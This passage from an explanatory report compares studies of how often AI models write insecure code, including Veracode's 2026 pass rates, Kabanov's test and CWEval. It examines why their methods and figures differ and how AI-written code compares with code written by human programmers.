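The other disagreement is about what "safer" means. Every family in the later study became safer in the sense that a larger share of all attempts was both working and secure. Under a stricter definition, which requires security to improve faster than function, Google's flagships hardly became safer, at least on single attempts. But GPT's gap between function and security fell by more than half, so "not safer" is an odd description of that family even under the stricter definition.

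### Figures from companies that sell security tools

Veracode, which sells code scanners and a tool that repairs the flaws they find, has tested language models regularly since 2025, using prompts that don't mention security. According to its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the test has 80 tasks covering four weaknesses in four languages, and Veracode's own scanner grades the answers.

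In July 2026, Veracode's release *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported an average pass rate of 56%, almost unchanged from a year earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) tested 11 new models, and the "more than 100" mentioned in the release is a running total. The release also recommends several Veracode products.

Three months later, Veracode (2026) announced its first meaningful gain, to an average of 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first place with 73%. The company called this a record and gave the previous high as 68%, but GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% in Veracode's own October 2025 round. The test has 80 tasks, so the difference between 72% and 73% is about one task.

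Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compared the pass rates for each weakness:

| Weakness | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

The four October figures average 50.4%, well below the headline 62%. They rose by only about one point on average, while the headline figure rose by six. Vonk found that the 62% matches the plain average of the 18 models' scores, and suggests that the breakdown may weight the tasks differently. The October round tested 18 models instead of 11, so part of the gain could come from adding stronger models.

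July's figures have a similar problem. Veracode reported an average of 51% for coding models and 52% for general-purpose ones. If those groups include all the models, the overall average must be between 51% and 52%, not 56%. The breakdown may cover a different set of models, but Veracode doesn't explain this in its release. The six-point gain is therefore weak evidence of how much individual models improved.

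The result for log injection is more convincing because two very different methods, Veracode's scanner and CWEval's executed attacks, both found that models almost always fail to prevent it.

Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report published a harsher test in July 2026. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that Kabanov gave 200 tasks from two established benchmarks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw each task tested for. Those ranges imply that between 57% and 75% of each model's working code was insecure.

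Checkmarx, another application security company, paid for the study and said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. Both companies benefit if customers worry about AI-written code, which is a reason to check their methods but doesn't make the figures wrong.

### Why the figures differ so much

GPT-5.5 passed 68% of Veracode's tasks but at most 36% of Kabanov's. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote working, secure code 66% of the time on CWEval but at most 36% of the time in Kabanov's test. Each comparison involves models with the same name, so the differences must come mostly from the researchers' methods.

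| Study | Tasks | Grader | Prompt | What the rate counts | Broken code | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Pearce and colleagues, main set | 54 scenarios for 18 CWEs | CodeQL and people | Half-finished file | Distinct programs with the target flaw | Excluded only if it won't compile | 44% |
| *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, newest flagships | 119 tasks for 31 CWEs | Executed attacks | No mention of security | Single attempts that work but are insecure | In the total, but never counted as insecure | 13–28% |
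| Cannavale and colleagues | The same 119 tasks | Executed attacks | CWEval's prompts | Single attempts that work but are insecure | In the total, but never counted as insecure | 14% (newest GPT), 30% (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Veracode, October 2026 | Four weaknesses in four languages | Its own scanner | No mention of security | Tasks with a flaw in the answer | Not tested for function | 38% |
| Kabanov, reported by Lagonsin | 200 tasks from two benchmarks | The benchmarks' checks | The benchmarks' prompts | Answers that are broken or have the intended flaw | Counted as a failure | 64–76% |

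How a study counts broken code affects the results a lot for weak models and little for strong ones. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, 31% of all attempts worked but were insecure, 44% of the working programs were insecure, and 62% of attempts were either broken or insecure. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same three figures are 28%, 30% and 34%. So even if the Bochum researchers had counted failures as Kabanov did, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate would have been 34%, far below his 64% or more. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the tasks and graders.

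Veracode's average pass rate depends heavily on the choice of weaknesses, because models pass more than 80% of the tasks for two of the four weaknesses and fewer than 20% for the other two. If all four are weighted equally, dropping log injection from the October results would raise the average from 50% to 63%.

In 2021, cross-site scripting was among Copilot's better results and SQL injection among its worse ones, but in Veracode's 2026 tests models did better on SQL injection than on cross-site scripting. This is weak evidence that models have become worse at preventing cross-site scripting, because the tests used different languages and may have been graded differently. Pearce and colleagues accepted a program that passed a visitor's name to a page template, because the template might make the name safe, but a stricter grader could have rejected it. On CWEval, OpenAI's newest flagship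 model produced no working but insecure programs for cross-site scripting.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites two studies of older models whose results differ the most. Tihanyi and colleagues used formal verification, which checks a program mathematically, on 331,000 C programs and found at least 62% vulnerable. Toth and colleagues found exploitable vulnerabilities in at least 11% of 2,500 PHP websites written by GPT-4. The websites' rate was lower even though a whole website has more places for a mistake than a short C program. One reason may be that formal verification can report an overflow on an input that no user would ever enter, while a website flaw is exploitable only if an attacker can reach it.

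**Prompts** seem to matter less here, because Veracode and the Bochum researchers both left security out of theirs. Pearce and colleagues did ask for a safe solution in some scenarios, but this helped Copilot less than one might expect. In one, they asked for C code to safely list the contents of a folder chosen by the user, and all 21 programs allowed command injection.

### Ordinary use and human programmers

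The rates in the table don't measure how much AI-written code is insecure in ordinary use, which also depends on how often real tasks make the flaw possible and how often programmers leave it in. Nobody has measured either frequency well. If programmers caught half the mistakes in the earlier example of functions that open files, the share of insecure functions would fall from 2% to 1%, but the user studies suggest that people can be poor at noticing these flaws.

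Many programmers also use agents, which can run tests, search a project and call a scanner before they return code. Veracode tested models without such tools, and each CWEval task covers a single function. An agent might find and use the project's own function for cleaning log messages, but it could also copy an insecure pattern from another file.

The table also doesn't show whether models write less secure code than people, because no study in it gave the same tasks to human programmers. The user studies do have human baselines, but they compare people with and without an assistant, and they mostly involve older tools. The unaided group did better in Perry and colleagues' experiment and slightly better in Sandoval and colleagues'.

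The most recent baseline for human-written code comes from the 44 professionals who wrote no fully secure solution without Copilot. Their result can't be compared directly with the 66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the tasks were different and their solutions had to be fully secure, whereas a CWEval program only has to withstand the attack for one weakness. For a direct comparison, researchers would need to give developers CWEval's 119 tasks, leave security out of the instructions, and run the same attacks on their code.
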